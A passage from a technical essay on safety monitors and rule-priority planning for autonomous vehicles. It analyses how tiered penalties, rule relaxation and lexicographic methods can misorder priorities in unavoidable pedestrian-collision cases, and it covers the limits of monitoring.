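A monitor can avoid both errors by ranking manoeuvres instead of passing or failing them. It could score the network's proposal and a short list of alternatives, such as full braking, a swerve to each side and a few combinations, then carry out the one that ranks highest under the rulebook. If the model of the car and its surroundings is right, the result is never worse than the best manoeuvre on the list. The monitor can choose a manoeuvre in every situation, even when a collision is unavoidable. Ranking doesn't prove the comparative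 property, because a better manoeuvre may be missing from the list. Optimisation methods search many more manoeuvres, but some of these methods change the priority order.

### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

The optimiser in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* tries combinations of rule classes one at a time, giving up the least important rules first, until it finds a solution. Three classes give eight combinations. Suppose the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, not crossing the double line second and comfort last, and that the comfort rule limits braking to 3 m/s².

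With the pedestrian 17 m ahead, the program fails when it enforces everything. It also fails when it drops comfort alone, because the car can't stop in time, and when it drops the line alone, because the swerve is too sharp to be comfortable. The fourth attempt drops both and the car swerves, which is the correct result.

At 12 m those four attempts all fail. The fifth drops the collision rule but still enforces the other two, and it finds a solution in which the car stays in its lane, brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at 13.4 m/s. The published procedure stops at the first solution it finds, so in effect it ranks comfort above reducing the severity of the collision. It never tries full braking, which would reduce the impact speed to 10.2 m/s.

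Engineers can correct this by giving up all the less important classes whenever they give up a more important one, and then minimising violations in order of importance. This also reduces the number of combinations, which for the seven groups of rules in ScenicRules would fall from 128 under the published procedure to eight. If planning two seconds of driving meant solving 20 optimisation problems at 0.01 s each, trying all 128 combinations one after another would take about 26 s.

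*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that ranks paths only by which rules they satisfy. Such planners have the same weakness as the ScenicRules error value, in that they rank holding speed above full braking at 12 m.

### Slack variables in four tiers

Trying one combination of rules after another takes too long in an emergency. A faster approach lets the planner break any rule but penalises violations. Each rule gets a slack variable, which measures how far the plan breaks it, and the planner minimises a weighted sum of the slacks together with its ordinary driving objective.

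*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter et al., 2026) sorts the rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The planner squares each slack, the amount by which a plan breaks a rule, and multiplies it by 100 million, 100,000, 100 or 1, depending on the tier. Ten times a second, it plans the next 3 s and carries out the first step. The plan must stay within limits on acceleration, steering and speed, but it may break any other rule, including the one against collisions.

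The researchers tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios chosen for their complexity from Waymo's public driving data. They paired each run with a replay of the recorded human driver in the same scenario. For each rule, they calculated the share of time steps without a violation.

| | Planner | Human replay | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 safety and traffic rules | 93.6% | 93.7% | −0.04 |
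| Clearance from pedestrians and cyclists | 99.1% | 98.9% | +0.2 |
| Staying off surfaces that cars can't cross | 97.1% | 100% | −2.9 |
| Speed limit | 97.3% | 99.5% | −2.3 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 97.9% | 100% | −2.1 |

On average the planner did about as well as the human drivers, and two simpler planners scored about 2 points lower. But the average doesn't show the failures in the last three rows, two of which concern leaving the road. Those failures occurred mostly when the car ended up far from the human driver's path. The percentages are also inflated for rules that seldom apply. For example, a time step with no pedestrian nearby counts as a success.

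Ranking the rules in tiers mattered, and heavy penalties alone did not replace it. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight of 10,000, the average fell 0.91 points below the human average. With a weight of 100 million for every tier, it fell 1.03 points below.

The researchers also aimed for speed. The median calculation took 28 ms on a workstation, well within the 100 ms available. However, the slowest 1% took more than a second, and the longest took 5.74 s, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel 86 m. The researchers then limited the solver to 90 ms, after which it had to return its best plan so far. This cut the maximum to 104 ms, and about 12% of the calculations reached the limit.

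An unfinished plan may not be physically possible. In the worst case, the planned position after one step was 15.5 m from where the commands would have taken the car. The simulation therefore applies only the first command and calculates its effect with the vehicle model. This keeps the simulated car's movement realistic but doesn't make the unfinished plan a good one. Long calculations were most common in the hardest scenes, so the planner is most likely to run out of time in an emergency.

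### When the weights reverse the order

Hajieghrary and colleagues describe their planner as having a priority bias and say that it does not guarantee a strict order. One reason is the squaring, which leaves small violations at any finite weight. Suppose each unit by which the car breaks a safety rule saves *g* units of cost elsewhere, and the penalty for a violation *s* is *ws*². The planner then minimises *ws*² − *gs*, so it breaks the rule by

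*s* = *g* / 2*w*.

The researchers chose squares anyway because they made the solver more reliable.

These small violations may be harmless if the safety rule includes a generous margin. It does here, because the planner tries to keep the centres of the car and the pedestrian 3 m apart. The score causes a much worse reversal when a collision is unavoidable. For every time step in which the centres are less than 3 m apart, the planner squares the shortfall in squared distance. A car that goes past quickly spends fewer time steps close to the pedestrian.

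Suppose the pedestrian is 12 m ahead, and treat both the car and the pedestrian as points. Ignoring steering, which could lower the sum further, this sum is about 255 if the car brakes fully and hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s, and about 170 if it holds its speed and hits them at 15 m/s. The weight of 100 million would then favour the faster collision. The evaluation on the Waymo scenarios could not have revealed this flaw in the score, because it counted time steps with a violation and ignored impact speed. A penalty based on impact speed would correct the flaw.

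Solving the tiers strictly one after another would avoid the weights, but four tiers require five optimisations per decision. At 28 ms each, they would take 140 ms, which is too slow for ten decisions a second. In their study of weights, Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that the car normally use the weighted sum, with a monitor that switches to the strict calculation when the weights stop matching the priority order. Their monitor, which compares which rules the plan obeys and breaks, detected only some of the mismatches.

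### A sum that approaches the strict order

Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, change the weights during the calculation. Their cost function is

*F*(*x*, *k*) = *g*₀(*k*)*r*₀(*x*) + *g*₁(*k*)*r*₁(*x*) + …,

where *r*₀ is the most important rule, *r*₁ the next, and *k* counts the rounds of the search. As *k* grows, each weight becomes negligible compared with the one before it. For any two paths, the function ranks them correctly from some round onwards.

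The number of rounds needed depends on the paths. Suppose the collision weight is 1 and the line weight is 1/*k* in round *k*. With the pedestrian 17 m ahead, braking scores 25 and swerving scores 1/*k*, so the function ranks swerving as better from the first round. At 18.55 m, braking scores only 0.2, and swerving ranks as better only after round 5. If the collision score were 0.001, it would take more than 1,000 rounds. Any fixed number of rounds is therefore too small for some pairs of paths, just as any fixed weight is.

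The search starts with small differences between the weights because a planner that optimises the top rule alone can get stuck at a poor solution that a lower rule would have helped it avoid. In a driving case study, the method did better than optimising the rules one at a time.

Penlington and colleagues prove only that the search approaches points where no small change improves the top rule. This guarantee is weak in an emergency. With the pedestrian 17 m ahead, a complete swerve would avoid the collision, but full braking in the lane can satisfy the guarantee because a car that also steered slightly would still hit the pedestrian and have a little less grip for braking. The researchers leave open which kinds of problem allow the search to find the best solution for the whole order.

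### Knowing how far from the best a manoeuvre might be

The box search in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* considers the whole range of candidates, so it can't get stuck this way. Because its bounds are valid at every stage, the car could stop the search at any time and carry out the best manoeuvre found so far.

A monitor could record the remaining gap with every decision, so that investigators could later see whether the car had run out of computing time. But the bounds assume that the program can calculate each candidate's risk exactly. In traffic, the program would usually have to estimate the risk from simulated futures, and the gap doesn't include the error in that estimate. The estimates would also take a lot of computation, since 100 candidates with 1,000 possible futures each would require 100,000 short simulations per decision. The paper tests the method on an artificial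 problem with a known answer and on a simulated motorway merge with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort.

### Training with ranked objectives

Engineers can also try to build the order into the network. Reinforcement learning normally adds all the rewards into one number, so a policy can learn to accept more collisions in return for faster progress. With ranked objectives, training compares actions on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to choose between actions that are about equally good on the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Abouelazm and colleagues (2026), is an example.

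This approach may produce a better policy, but it does not guarantee how the policy will behave. The network has to estimate how each action will turn out, and a strict order is sensitive to errors in those estimates. With the pedestrian 12 m ahead, the collision score is 105 for braking at once and 150 for braking late. If the network estimates the late score as 100, it will choose to brake late while following its ranking perfectly. Errors are most likely in situations that are rare in training, and unavoidable collisions are among the rarest. Training with ranked objectives is therefore best used to reduce how often a monitor has to step in.

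### What a monitor leaves unproved

A monitor can only protect people whom the car has detected. Hajieghrary and colleagues gave their planner the true position of every road user and left out sensing errors and delays in the brakes and steering. On the road, if the network and the monitor use the same camera and it misses a pedestrian, the network proposes driving on and the monitor allows it. A second type of sensor helps, but engineers can't just multiply the two failure rates, because heavy rain or fog can impair both sensors at once. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is one in a million only if their failures are unrelated.

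The proof also depends on the model of the car. A monitor designed for a dry road may wait until the pedestrian is 18.6 m away before it brakes. If the road has only half the expected grip, the car hits the pedestrian at 10.6 m/s. Always assuming poor grip would make the monitor brake much too early on dry roads, so the car needs a reliable estimate of the grip.

The moment when the monitor takes over needs its own analysis. If switching adds a 0.1 s delay that the model doesn't include, a car that was supposed to stop just in front of the pedestrian hits them at 4.9 m/s. The network may also have started another manoeuvre, such as a swerve, and a fallback that straightens the wheels partway through can steer the car back into the pedestrian's path. Engineers therefore have to prove that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over, including those in which the car is already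 turning.

Finally, the monitor can cause harm by triggering an emergency stop when nothing is wrong. Suppose it makes ten checks a second and does so wrongly once in a million checks. Each car would then brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make 3,600 such stops daily, some of them with another vehicle close behind. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces these stops but leaves less room to prevent real collisions.

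The comparative property has to apply to what the whole car does, so testers should check the network and the monitor together and count a harmful intervention by the monitor as a violation. Retraining the network affects this evidence even if the monitor stays the same, because the new version may propose more actions that the monitor rejects. The car would then rely on its fallback more often than it did in testing.
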